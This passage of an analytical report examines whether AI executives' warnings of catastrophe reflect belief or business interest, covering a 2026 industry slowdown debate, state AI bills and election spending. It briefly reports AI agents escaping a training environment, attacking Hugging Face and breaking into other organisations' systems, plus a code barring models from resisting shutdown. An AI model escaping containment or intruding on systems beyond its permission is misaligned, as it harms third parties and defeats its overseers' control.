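Publishing weights may give a company a reason to play down the danger, as assumed so far, but the belief that the danger is small could also come first. Leaders who think catastrophe is very unlikely have little reason to withhold a model's weights, and may publish them because of that belief. Companies that publish weights would then tend to have dismissive leaders even if nobody had ever adjusted a statement to suit the business.

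Some evidence from Mistral supports this. Mensch told TIME that the company's open approach attracted scientists who, like its founders, preferred the days when researchers shared their work freely. That preference comes from academic life and is older than Mistral. In *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, he also argued to Gil that openness is the right way to make AI secure and well evaluated, since outsiders can examine a published model. A person who believes this will see no conflict between safety and publishing. However, Mensch's known statements about catastrophe all date from after he founded the company, so they can't show whether his views on it or the company came first.

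The order is clearer at Meta and OpenAI. Zuckerberg doubted the danger, and Sutskever planned in 2016 for OpenAI to become less open, before their companies developed their policies on weights. But Zuckerberg gave mostly commercial reasons for publishing Llama, so his doubts probably removed an objection to the plan rather than motivating it.

If a chief executive's beliefs decide whether his company publishes its weights, he should stop publishing if he becomes frightened, even at a loss. If the publishing policy decides what he says about the danger, he should find reasons to stay calm for as long as publishing is profitable. Mensch's case doesn't show which explanation is right, because neither his opinion of the danger nor Mistral's basic strategy has changed much since 2023. Mistral does keep some of its best models closed, but Mensch told TIME that the company had always intended to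 charge for premium features, and he didn't mention safety.

If the beliefs did come first, they explain part of the difference from Anthropic that the comparison attributes to open weights. Both influences could also affect the same person. Someone may found an open-weights company because he sees little danger, and then find it hard to reconsider that view once his customers depend on the published models.

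## How companies answered the calls for a slowdown in 2026

Executives' statements about catastrophe are usually hard to compare because they come from different years and answer different questions. But in September 2026, Amodei proposed that the industry slow down, and within about a week several of his competitors, suppliers and investors had replied to his proposal.

Pressure had been building inside the companies. In July, employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", a phrase Amodei later used for his plan. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that it and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control" (Raj, 2026, *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing*). He also wrote that AI developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown* reports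 that his post attracted more than 100 million views.

Coxon made a claim about sincerity as well as danger, and he was well placed to make it because he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks it is irrelevant whether the resignation was part of an orchestrated campaign. That may be irrelevant to whether AI is dangerous, but it matters a lot for judging motives. A campaign to sell Anthropic's shares would be unlikely to accuse Anthropic of recklessness.

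### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

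His plan has three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators:** each leading company gives outside inspectors lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- **Coordination among democracies:** companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
- **Global coordination:** democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China's.

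According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thinks the easiest international agreement to reach would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thinks an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

Amodei doesn't want to stop training models. He says the pause that Musk and others called for in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

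Commercial interest could explain why he wants a slowdown now that Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI, but it explains less well why he sees no sense in the 2023 pause, which would have given Anthropic time to catch up. However, he also says that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "commercial advantage", and a company risks little by calling for a sacrifice its competitors must share. The offer to admit evaluators is better evidence of his sincerity, since Anthropic made it without waiting for anyone else.

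### Three questions in each answer

Someone can think the danger is real and still oppose a slowdown, or want a slowdown but distrust the government to run it. News reports mostly sorted the replies into those for a slowdown and those against it. The table instead treats the danger, the slowdown and the government's role as separate questions, with "unclear" where a reported answer doesn't settle one of them. Most of the answers come from an AP round-up on Boston 25 News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, and a Reuters round-up in TimesLIVE.

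| Speaker | Is the danger real? | Should the industry slow down? | Should government act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Yes | Yes, though progress would still be rapid | Yes, with national safety rules |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Yes | Backed the call, but expects research to continue | Doubts that officials can judge models; prefers testing by rivals |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes, with details still to settle | Wants an industry-funded standards body |
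| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Yes, if people lose control | Welcomes "deliberate pacing" | Wants many countries and fields represented |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Yes | Unclear; shares the aim of developing AI safely | Unclear |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Partly; says companies must make their models safe | No; each company should set its own pace | No; competition and liability are enough |
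| Amazon | Unclear in September; its cloud chief criticised safety "hype" in November | No | Unclear |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | No | No | No |

Only Huang flatly denied the danger in September. The others disagreed mainly about what to do, and dividing them into two camps hides this. Business Standard's *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* reprinted a New York Times map that places both Hassabis and Zuckerberg in the middle, although one supported Amodei's slowdown and the other rejected it.

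Altman went further than he had in years, saying that pacing would have significant downsides but would be worth it, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He promised to admit evaluators and to publish regular reports on AI that behaves in unexpected or unauthorised ways. He also said that OpenAI was collaborating with Anthropic and Google (Gonzalez, 2026, *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*). He therefore counts as "warn" again from September 2026.

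Altman also had to explain an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. Treating it as a problem for the whole industry makes OpenAI look less careless, and Amodei helped by writing that every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it. Still, Altman could have promised better security at OpenAI without accepting that it should develop AI more slowly.

Musk committed to less than his words "Dario is right" suggested. He soon added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Delaying releases would do little about Amodei's first worry, which is about what happens while companies are building models. That summer Musk had told *The Economist* that competitors should get a week or two to review one another's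 new models. Competitors would have the expertise and the incentive to find faults, but xAI would also get an early look at models better than its own.

Hassabis said the direction of Amodei's essay was correct. Google had announced in August that he would step down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. This time, then, a warning came from a senior officer of the parent company, so it is harder to treat DeepMind as a separate start-up with its own message.

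### Nadella's post

Nadella's post of 13 September largely supports Amodei, although the journalists Kalley Huang and Mike Isaac quoted him in an article mostly about Amodei's critics, *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. The Tribune's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella backs need for evaluators for AI systems* (2026) includes much of the post. Nadella wrote that AI which doesn't help humanity and stay under human control is "not worth pursuing". He also supported embedded evaluators and wanted ways to make the effort "more than just talk", but he didn't commit Microsoft to admitting any evaluators.

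His main reservation was about who would be in charge. He said that a handful of organisations couldn't control AI governance, that both closed and open models should thrive, and that businesses should control their own knowledge and the models they adapt. NDTV's *Not Worth Pursuing If* connects this with his earlier complaint that businesses reveal their knowledge when they use AI, on top of paying for it. Microsoft sells this kind of choice and control through its cloud business.

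The next day Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models. The draft bars them from resisting interruption or shutdown and from expanding their own goals, according to 虎嗅网's *微软开始强调“人类控制权* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Microsoft also said it was willing to give up some generality and autonomy to keep its models safe. The article calls this both a position on safety and a practical business strategy, because banks and hospitals won't let AI agents act for them unless they can limit what the agents do, record it and stop them. As in Suleyman's essay the year before, Microsoft argued on principle for a product it also had a commercial interest in selling.

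### Zuckerberg's appeal to the market

Zuckerberg replied on 15 September that AI companies have a strong incentive to align their models because people won't want agents that fail to do what they ask. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to do the same (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe*). He also said Meta was devoting a significant majority of its computing power to serving people rather than to a race to build self-improving AI.

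The Muse delay shows that a company can slow down on its own when customers might blame it for a bad product. But customers have much less influence over what happens before a product exists. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a training environment, and no customer chose them. Zuckerberg also relied on companies' fear of liability. That should work for ordinary accidents, but a company can't pay for damage far greater than its own value, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the disasters Amodei described.

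### Huang and Nvidia's interests

Huang has counted as "dismiss" since 2023, when he compared AI to a microwave oven. In September 2026 he told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. Coxon had mentioned the end of the decade, so Huang was ruling out catastrophe only by then. Even so, zero is more extreme than any estimate the leading warners gave, because it leaves no room for error. Evan Hubinger, for example, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years, which leaves plenty of room for him to be wrong.

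Huang and Amodei both spoke at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference on 15 September. Huang said a company should pause if its product was unsafe and should otherwise "run as fast as they can". He therefore agreed with Amodei that a company must sometimes stop, but he trusted each company to decide when. He also said that "market forces are already there" and that the industry needed no new laws.

Nvidia doesn't need investors to pay for its next product, but it depends on AI companies buying chips and would lose sales if a slowdown made them cancel or delay orders. Amodei's plan might not reduce orders, because it allows training to continue and companies also need chips to run their existing models. He told the same conference that businesses were using perhaps only 5% or 10% of the value AI could provide even if it stopped improving.

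China gives Nvidia a more direct reason to oppose Amodei. He supports restrictions on the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, and he and Huang had already clashed in public over such restrictions. Huang has a commercial reason to discredit him, however likely extinction is, because lawmakers who trust Amodei's warnings may also accept his advice about chips.

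Nvidia had also agreed earlier that month to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish open models, for $12.9 billion. Restrictions on published weights would reduce the value of that purchase. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, didn't ask for a slowdown even though OpenAI's agents had attacked his company. He said a few leading companies couldn't solve AI safety by working in private.

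Huang had attacked the warnings at another conference the week before Amodei's essay came out. He said AI companies were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products, and asked, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" That is a plausible motive for talking about software flaws but a poor explanation for warnings of extinction, which no security product would prevent. Nvidia would also sell more chips if hysteria increased AI sales.

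### Amazon, an investor in Anthropic

If the warnings made Anthropic more valuable, one would expect Amazon to welcome them. Its large stake in Anthropic produced a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to AdExchanger's *Unrealized AI Investments Drag Amazon’s Income* (2026). In October 2026, Amazon was widely expected to gain the most from Anthropic's share sale, according to The Daily Upside's *Amazon Suffers Untimely E-Commerce Slowdown*.

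Unlike Anthropic, Amazon called in September for safeguards without a slowdown, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Calls for AI Safeguards Without a Slowdown. Can AWS Benefit?* (2026). On 23 November Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, AWS, wrote that "hype" about AI safety could distract leaders from building better software. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* reports his comparison with a car, whose driver relies on good brakes and steering and uses the emergency brake only as a last resort. He also argued that an AI agent should never have wider permissions than the person operating it. Moore's *Get the foundation right* (2026) presents Garman's post as an attempt to play down fears over AI and a call to deploy it boldly.

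This is good advice for a business that gives an agent access to its files, but it is less useful to a developer whose agents have already found a way around the limits it set. Garman also said that engineers could control outcomes "regardless of what's running inside" an AI system, which is the kind of assurance cloud customers want.

Amazon had a lot to lose from a slowdown. It planned to spend $220 billion on data centres and other investments in 2026, and AWS revenue in the third quarter was $46 billion, up 39% from a year earlier. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said demand still exceeded capacity. Voters had also rejected the rapid expansion of data centres that November, so Amazon had good reason to reassure the public when Garman wrote.

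Amazon may have acted against Anthropic. In June, Jassy and other technology leaders raised security concerns about Anthropic's most advanced models with the Trump administration, according to a Reuters source cited in Income Magazine's *Amazon şi-a exprimat îngrijorarea faţă de modelele AI ale Anthropic*. The administration then ordered Anthropic to deny foreign citizens access to two of its models, and Anthropic withdrew both worldwide. Amazon did not confirm the report. If it is accurate, Jassy put the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic at risk, so that stake alone can't explain Amazon's position.

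The concern in June was about hacking, so Jassy and Amazon as a company both count as "silent" on catastrophic risk. Garman counts as "dismiss" from November 2026, though he is less dismissive than Huang.

### The motives that critics alleged

Critics accused Amodei of several motives, and some accusations fit his proposal better than others. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, told the companies to stop pretending that their motives were "purely altruistic". He said that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it. This is a fair challenge to any company that demands new laws before it will take precautions itself. But an agreement that left out even one capable developer would not remove the danger, and competition law may prevent rivals from agreeing to limit what they make.

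Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, focused on competition law. He called the leading companies "a cartel by any other name" that wanted to bend the rules and dictate terms to everyone else. Amodei did write that some forms of coordination would need government support because they are "legally challenging". Gomez's charge therefore concerns something Amodei wants, and it is the best support in this dispute for the regulatory capture version of the hype hypothesis. Altman partly distanced himself from this request by saying that OpenAI didn't need an exemption from competition law to work on safety.

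Huang's other allegation is weaker. He said that existing liability laws already covered the harm AI might do and warned against letting "this doomsday narrative" exempt companies from them. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote in November that new regulation should not weaken liability and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Amodei may have been responding to critics like Huang. But a company trying to escape liability would be unwise to spend years saying publicly that its product could kill people, because those statements would help anyone who later sued it.

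The venture capitalist Bill Gurley objected that outside evaluators shouldn't be people the companies know. Critics had questioned whether Anthropic was too close to METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that Amodei had mentioned. Such closeness would be a good reason to have someone other than the companies choose the evaluators, though a company that wanted only the appearance of scrutiny could have found evaluators with less expertise.

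China's state-backed *Global Times* said Amodei's true aim was to hold back Chinese AI. The paper was partly right, since he does want to limit China's access to chips, but he has never hidden this. Eric Xu of the Chinese technology company Huawei was more generous, saying Chinese developers might not yet be advanced enough to experience the risks that American companies with far more computing power had noticed. On this view, a company warns partly because of what it has seen its own models do. That fits OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had both broken into other organisations' systems. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Musk had been warning for years before anyone had such models.

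The critics' own interests got less attention. Gomez competes with the companies he called a cartel, and Huang and Zuckerberg would both gain if AI kept advancing quickly. Amodei replied that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. His advice also applies to Anthropic, which is now a large technology company.

### What had changed by December

In September, the newsletter Big Technology argued that the warnings could easily hurt a share sale by Anthropic. Any harm they did was too small to keep the company's November sale from setting a record. This weakens the newsletter's case against the sales version of the hype hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the warnings helped, because investors also had Anthropic's rapidly growing revenue to consider.

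In the same month, Amodei (2026) openly described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how Anthropic benefits from its reputation for caution. He wrote that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Other companies then usually become much more interested in that practice. He presents this as a way to make the whole industry safer. It also confirms that safety helps Anthropic compete for staff, although a practice gives it little advantage once rivals copy it.

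Amodei still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi found no explanation of how Anthropic would discover this.

Some of the people who rejected a coordinated slowdown also accepted voluntary checks. In late September, technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. NDTV Profit reported that Meta and Nvidia signed it along with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The accord has no legal force, so we can infer little from the signatures about what any of these companies would give up.

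Anthropic and OpenAI had both let outside evaluators in by December. But thezvi reports that neither had given them the full employee-like access it had promised, partly because the companies wanted to protect their intellectual property. Giving outside evaluators access was the part of Amodei's September proposals that a company could carry out without a law or a rival's consent.

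## What each company asked lawmakers to do

A voluntary accord requires little of a company, but a law can force it to spend money or delay a product, and may hurt its competitors more. If the regulatory capture version of the hype hypothesis is right, companies that warn of catastrophe should ask for rules that burden their rivals more than themselves, and companies that dismiss the danger should resist those rules. The second prediction is a weak test, because most companies resist regulation whatever they think of the danger. The first is more useful, and it fails if a company that warns of catastrophe fights the rules or asks for rules that fall mainly on itself.

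### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 the Californian state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the first serious attempt in the United States to legally require AI developers to guard against catastrophe. The bill, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, required developers to write a safety and security protocol before they began training a very large model, and to be able to shut the model down completely. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) also lists annual audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. According to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*, the bill required developers to take "reasonable care" that their models didn't cause a catastrophe, and those who broke the rules could face lawsuits and civil penalties.

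The bill applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the bill's supporters put the cost of training such a model at over $100 million. The duties would therefore have fallen on a few rich companies, including every American developer whose leaders were warning of catastrophe. The supporters also promised a public computing cluster to help start-ups.

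OpenAI opposed the bill. Fifteen months earlier, in May 2023, Altman had signed the statement on extinction and told senators that he wanted a federal agency to license the most capable models. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) supported federal regulation but argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Wiener answered that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers also criticised the company's position in their own letter.

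Google DeepMind and Meta also opposed the bill, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic first objected to important parts of it. After Wiener amended it, Amodei gave it cautious support, saying its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk also supported it.

The capture version predicts nearly the opposite. Complying with a safety law costs a large company a smaller share of its revenue, so Google, Meta and OpenAI should have supported SB 1047, and Anthropic and xAI, which were much smaller in 2024, should have opposed it. Instead, the three larger companies opposed it and the two smaller ones supported it. Anthropic and xAI might have hoped that the bill would slow the larger companies down, but it would have slowed Anthropic and xAI too.

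Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. He objected that it applied only to the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. People who worry about regulatory capture usually have the opposite complaint, that safety laws burden small developers.

### State laws and the attempt to override them

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a milder bill that Newsom signed. The largest developers must publish the framework they use to manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not require audits or a shutdown switch. It keeps the same computing threshold, but most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

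New York's RAISE Act, written by state assembly member Alex Bores, was originally stricter. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after securing changes that brought it close to California's law. The law takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois legislature passed a safety bill for the most advanced models, SB 315, in 2026.

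Some Republicans in Congress wanted federal law to override state AI laws, an approach called preemption. In 2025 they proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing those state laws, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

The Future of Life Institute's record of the five American developers looks like this:

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Cautious support after changes | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Musk supported it |
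| SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed | No public position | Opposed through a trade group | No public position | No public position |
| RAISE Act (2025) | None recorded | None recorded | Opposed through trade groups | Opposed through trade groups | No public position |
| Federal override (2025) | Opposed | Supported | Wanted federal leadership | Supported | No public position |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Opposed through a trade group | Opposed through a trade group | No public position |

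A trade group represents many members, so its position is weaker evidence of any one member's position. Still, Google's lobbying looks much like Meta's, although Hassabis and Zuckerberg talk about catastrophe very differently. If Google's management saw DeepMind's warnings as a way to get useful regulation, it would be odd for the company to oppose almost every bill the warnings might have helped pass.

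The companies' lobbying in Europe was even more alike. OpenAI, Google and Meta all asked the European Union not to put strict duties on general-purpose models, and OpenAI and Google wanted the duties to depend on how customers used them. Mensch of Mistral wanted the same division. He later called the EU's AI Act "far from ideal" but workable. Whether a company's leaders warned or dismissed made little difference to what the company wanted. (The Chinese companies' records are hard to compare with these. DeepSeek and Alibaba helped to draft national standards on the security of generative AI and on labelling its output, neither of which deals with catastrophe.)

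OpenAI and Anthropic used similar language about state laws in 2025 but wanted states to do different things. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones, but it wanted states to act until Congress did. OpenAI wanted California to defer to federal and international guidelines. It told Newsom that a patchwork "could slow innovation without improving safety", and argued in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* that federal guidelines would also help start-ups compete.

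Companies' positions on preemption also test the distraction version. Many state laws deal with present harms such as deepfakes and discrimination, so a company that talked about extinction to avoid those laws should want Congress to override them. Anthropic asked Congress not to override them. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) says federal law should displace state law only on catastrophic risks, and only if the federal rules are at least as strict as the strongest rules it proposes.

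### Whom the size thresholds spared

In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and of harming start-ups by encouraging state laws. The thresholds in the laws weaken the claim about start-ups, because few start-ups have $500 million in revenue or can afford to train a model large enough for SB 53 to cover.

Anthropic's own proposals spare small companies as well. *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested exempting smaller developers, with possible cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or equipment. The June 2026 framework covers only developers that build models taking more than 10^25 operations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, so it includes models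 trained with less computation. But Anthropic raised its suggested revenue cut-off fivefold, and a company trying to hold back small rivals would have lowered it.

The proposal would require developers to test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, publish a report on those risks at least every six months, and give independent evaluators access to their most capable models. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, so the largest companies, including Anthropic, would face the highest fines.

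The critics' best reply is that compliance would take a larger share of revenue from companies just above the thresholds than from the largest developers. If testing, reporting and outside evaluation cost each developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $500 million would spend 4% of it on them, while a company with revenue of $65 billion, roughly Anthropic's rate in the summer of 2026, would spend 0.03%. Anthropic also already publishes much of the required material, so it would have less to change than xAI, for example. A challenger such as Cohere or Mistral could outgrow its exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

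Anthropic has almost certainly noticed this advantage. But the advantage depends on Anthropic's present size, so it can't explain why Anthropic supported SB 1047 when it was one of the smallest companies the bill would have covered.

Developers that publish weights have a further objection. Anthropic suggests that a government agency might, in extreme cases, restrict access to a model already in use, which is impossible once the weights are published. Opponents of SB 1047 similarly complained that it favoured closed models, and Mistral complained to Axios that the Future of Life Institute's index penalises open ones. Strict rules on catastrophic risk could therefore give Anthropic and OpenAI an advantage over Mistral or Meta, although OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have given it this advantage.

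Anthropic's requests about China fit the capture version best. When it announced a political donation in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) repeated Amodei's call for tighter controls on chip exports and asked for measures against "distillation attacks", in which a company trains its model on answers from a competitor's model. These measures would burden Chinese developers but place almost no burden on Anthropic, and those against distillation would directly protect its product. Amodei may well believe that authoritarian governments must not gain the lead, but this policy fits both that belief and his company's interests, so it isn't evidence of which matters more.

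### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies and their executives also spent heavily to influence who would write future laws. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the first large AI super PAC, began in August 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and its two founders gave a combined $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The super PAC opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and says it wants a single national framework. It claimed that it and its affiliates, including non-profits, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS reported.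 But federal filings showed $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

OpenAI says the Brockmans gave the money personally, and its head of global affairs says the company doesn't directly fund any super PAC. The distinction between personal and company donations matters for judging OpenAI, but lawmakers the group helped would have known where its largest donors worked or invested.

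On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards. When it announced the first gift, Anthropic (2026) mentioned the danger of AI systems acting outside their users' control, so it openly uses its warnings to argue for regulation. Anthropic's terms forbid the group to use the money to influence any candidate's election, although news reports often treated it as election spending. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains that such a non-profit can usually spend only a minority of its money on elections. The gifts may therefore have helped candidates indirectly, because the more the group spends on public education, the more of its other donors' money it can spend on elections.

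Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC tied to the non-profit. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to the same side, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Some OpenAI employees therefore gave money to oppose a group that OpenAI's president had funded.

Meta put $65 million of company money into four super PACs, apparently because it feared a patchwork of state AI laws, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. Two of the PACs later refunded $25 million, which Meta described only as part of "adjustments", according to Anastasakos (2026) in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*. Musk spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections, far more than any of the AI groups, but xAI took no recorded position on the four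 later measures in the table.

The most expensive fight was over Bores, who ran for Congress in New York. A committee in Leading the Future's network spent $8.3 million against him, and one tied to Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the June Democratic primary 39% to 35%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation because OpenAI employees objected so strongly. By its own count, Public First spent more than $63 million over the campaign, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that both networks had spent much less on the general election than on the primaries, as voters turned against data centres and worried about their jobs.

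The sums are small relative to the companies' size. Anthropic's $40 million is about 0.06% of its annual revenue at the summer's rate, so the donation isn't much of a sacrifice. The recipients are more informative than the amounts. If strict rules protected OpenAI from competitors, its president and one of its main investors would have little reason to fund the group fighting those rules.

### Warnings as a way to get weak rules

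A subtler version of the capture claim is that AI companies want regulation, but only mild rules that they helped write. On this view, talking gravely about danger gets a company into the negotiations, where it can weaken the rules. Charlie Blaettler, who works for a group formed to oppose Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" because they know what the public wants.

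Some of OpenAI's record fits this well. In 2023 Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency while OpenAI was asking European officials to weaken the AI Act. The company then opposed SB 1047, supported a federal override of state laws and, in 2026, endorsed Illinois's bill as part of a "common baseline" among states. In autumn 2026 its executives were calling for federal safety rules while Leading the Future was still spending Brockman's first donation. A mild national law that replaced stricter state ones would give OpenAI most of what it has asked for.

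Warnings of catastrophe played no part in OpenAI's earlier lobbying. OpenAI argued against SB 1047 on grounds of innovation, talent and competition with China, as any technology company might. Altman said least about extinction in 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI was opposing or trying to pre-empt state laws. The hype explanation fits the period since September 2026 better, because Altman is now both warning of catastrophe and asking for federal legislation.

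Anthropic also weakened a bill. Before it supported SB 1047, it asked Wiener to drop a planned state agency and to let the attorney general sue over poor safety practices only if a disaster had happened or was imminent. Wiener largely agreed. A critic could say that Anthropic used its reputation for caution to weaken the bill, and that SB 53, which it endorsed a year later, required even less.

By July 2026, several states had passed the kind of transparency laws Anthropic had supported, but the company said transparency alone was no longer enough. It now wanted governments to be able to check companies' safety claims and to slow or block dangerous models. A company using fear to get weak rules would have had good reason to stop at SB 53.

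Anthropic's framework is less firm on this point than its announcement suggests. Anthropic recommends outside evaluation and fines, but it presents the power to block a model as a set of options and says lawmakers could start with a lighter version. Anthropic may also risk little by asking Congress for strict rules that Congress is unlikely to pass. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that any AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate. Anthropic's endorsements of the California and Illinois bills are better evidence of what it will accept, because those bills had a real chance of becoming law.

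## Which explanation fits best

Companies whose leaders disagreed about catastrophe often wanted similar laws, so their lobbying is weak evidence about why some of them warn of it. Their leaders' public records are a better test of the three explanations. The table gives a chief executive's early view only if he put it on record before he had a large commercial stake in AI, because a later view might be a result of his business rather than a reason for it.

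| Company | Business model | Weights of its best models | View on record before a stake | Chief executive's label | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI-only | Closed | None on catastrophe | Amodei: warn | Company: warn |
| OpenAI | AI-only | Closed | Fear (2015) | Altman: warn, but mixed from late 2023 to August 2026 | Company: mixed over the same period |
| Google | Established | Closed | None | Pichai: mixed | Company: silent; Hassabis and Legg: warn |
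| xAI | AI-only until SpaceX bought it in 2026 | Newest closed, older ones published | Fear (2014) | Musk: warn | Company: silent |
| Microsoft | Established | Sells access to closed and open models | None | Nadella: mixed | Suleyman: warn from November 2025 |
| Meta | Established | Published, then closed, then partly published again | None | Zuckerberg: dismiss in 2016, mixed from 2024 | Company: dismiss, then mixed; LeCun: dismiss; Wang: warn |
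| Mistral | AI-only | Mostly published | None | Mensch: dismiss | Company: silent until September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | AI-only | Published | None | Liang: silent | Company: silent |
| Z.ai | AI-only | Published | None | Zhang: warn from October 2025 | Company: silent; Tang: mixed |
| Alibaba | Established | Published | None | Silent | Company: silent |
| Nvidia | Established | Mainly sells chips | None | Huang: dismiss | |
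| Amazon | Established | Mainly sells computing | None | Jassy: silent | Company: silent; Garman: dismiss |

### Counting the fits and misfits

Each company's score depends on its chief executive's most recent label. "Warn" fits a prediction that the company will warn, and "silent" or "dismiss" fits a prediction that it won't. The result is unclear if the label is "mixed" or if the explanation makes no definite prediction about the company. For comparison, the first row tests the simple hype hypothesis, which predicts that every company will warn because warnings help any company sell AI.

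| Explanation | Fits | Misfits | No clear result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple hype | 4: Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | 5: Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Nvidia, Amazon | 3: Google, Microsoft, Meta |
| Business model | 6: Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai, Alibaba, Nvidia, Amazon | 2: Mistral, DeepSeek | 4: Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI |
| Open weights | 5: Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba | 1: Z.ai | 6: Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Amazon |
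| Prior beliefs | 2: OpenAI, xAI | 0 | 10: all the others |

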